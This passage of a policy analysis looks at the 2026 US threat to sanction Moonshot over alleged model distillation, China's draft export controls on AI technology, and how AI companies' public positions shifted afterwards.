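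The government seems to wait until visitors have left before it acts, but there are only two examples, and paperwork can also take three months. The October measures came between two summits, so the prospect of a meeting did not stop all action. If officials were holding back a penalty on Moonshot only because of the September visit, they could have imposed it in October with the others.

The accounts of the Shenzhen talks do not suggest that Trump traded away the threat. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said both countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such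 agreement in the written statements. A private understanding about Moonshot is possible, but nobody has reported one.

Disagreement among officials made action harder. Lutnick's department publishes the Entity List, and if he did stall chip controls that the president had approved, he could easily have stalled a listing of Moonshot too. He was already less concerned about Kimi K3 than his colleagues were. But Bessent's department controls sanctions, and Bessent had made the threat. He may have lacked approval from Wiles or Trump, which would also mean disagreement, at a higher level.

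The difficulty of enforcement probably also discouraged a ban, although no official appears to have given it as the reason. Under the narrower DeepSeek order, even an agency that can demand information from its suppliers may struggle to find out which products contain a DeepSeek model, and the government has far less information about what private firms run on their own servers. This is a good reason not to forbid the use of Kimi K3, but not a reason to spare Moonshot from sanctions, since Treasury can freeze a company's assets without inspecting anyone's servers.

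Bessent may have preferred to keep sanctions on Moonshot as a threat because the accusation against the company was hard to defend. The administration never published its evidence that Moonshot had distilled Fable, and many American researchers doubted the case. Bessent could have imposed sanctions without proving theft in court, but he would then have had to defend them while leading talks with Beijing and while American firms were using Moonshot's model.

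### Beijing's response

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the threat on July 27 by rejecting the accusations about distillation and threatening countermeasures, TechRepublic reported. The state-run newspaper China Daily ran the headline *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

Washington had a recent reason to take this seriously. On June 22 China had barred exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American companies, including defense suppliers and two rare-earth producers, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. The ministry said it was responding to the US expanding its list of Chinese military companies, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). Beijing does not appear to have taken a comparable step over the AI sanctions threat, and it had no occasion to, since Washington never sanctioned Moonshot.

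Beijing's reply to the October measures was angry but only verbal. The commerce ministry accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and called for the restrictions to be removed, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). It described the federal order as covering products from Chinese companies in general, but the order covers only DeepSeek and its affiliates. The ministry also urged Washington to make good use of the new AI dialogue and promised "all necessary measures" without naming any.

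By then China had published a more substantial policy. On October 16 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The proposal would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26 (Token Runner, *Beijing's Turn*, 2026). The proposed bans include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defense, core government work or critical information systems (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). An ordinary coding model would not obviously fit either description.

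AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministries' draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. American companies could therefore keep the Kimi and Qwen models they already have. But if a future Kimi model contained a restricted technology, Moonshot might still need the government's permission to publish the weights.

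The draft would also leave foreigners free to use Chinese models through an API, while controlling the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology. An American security officer would want nearly the opposite, because an API sends a company's data to the developer. If Beijing ever used its licences to hold back the best weights, American companies that wanted those models would have to use the API, despite the greater risk.

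China's new catalogue of AI technology controls is still a draft, but companies have had to register certain transfers in advance since October 16, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). The requirement did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4.

The dates offer little support for reading the draft as retaliation for Bessent's threat. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* traces closed-door talks about limiting foreign access to China's best models back to June, before Kimi K3 was publicly released. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable models inside China. The draft also came out three days before Washington made the DeepSeek order public. The commerce ministry called the revision routine and denied that it was directed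 at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The list has 23 new entries on AI, which makes "routine" hard to believe, but China could want to keep valuable technology at home whatever Bessent did.

### Whether the companies changed their minds

No company that took a public position in July appears to have reversed it since. OpenAI's position shifted most visibly, mostly in the first few days, when the company signed the open-weights letter after initially not signing it. In August it told the New York Times that both open and closed models had a role, and repeated that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework. Anthropic declined to comment for the same article, so Amodei's July post remains its position.

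Greg Brockman was uncertain about Moonshot in July, but OpenAI accused it on September 30. What OpenAI said it knew had changed, which is compatible with the letter's earlier request for action against unlawful extraction.

Moonshot cut hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro as a safety measure. This was a bigger change in practice than any of the American companies made in their views. Washington had threatened Moonshot over copying but had not asked it to do anything about safety.
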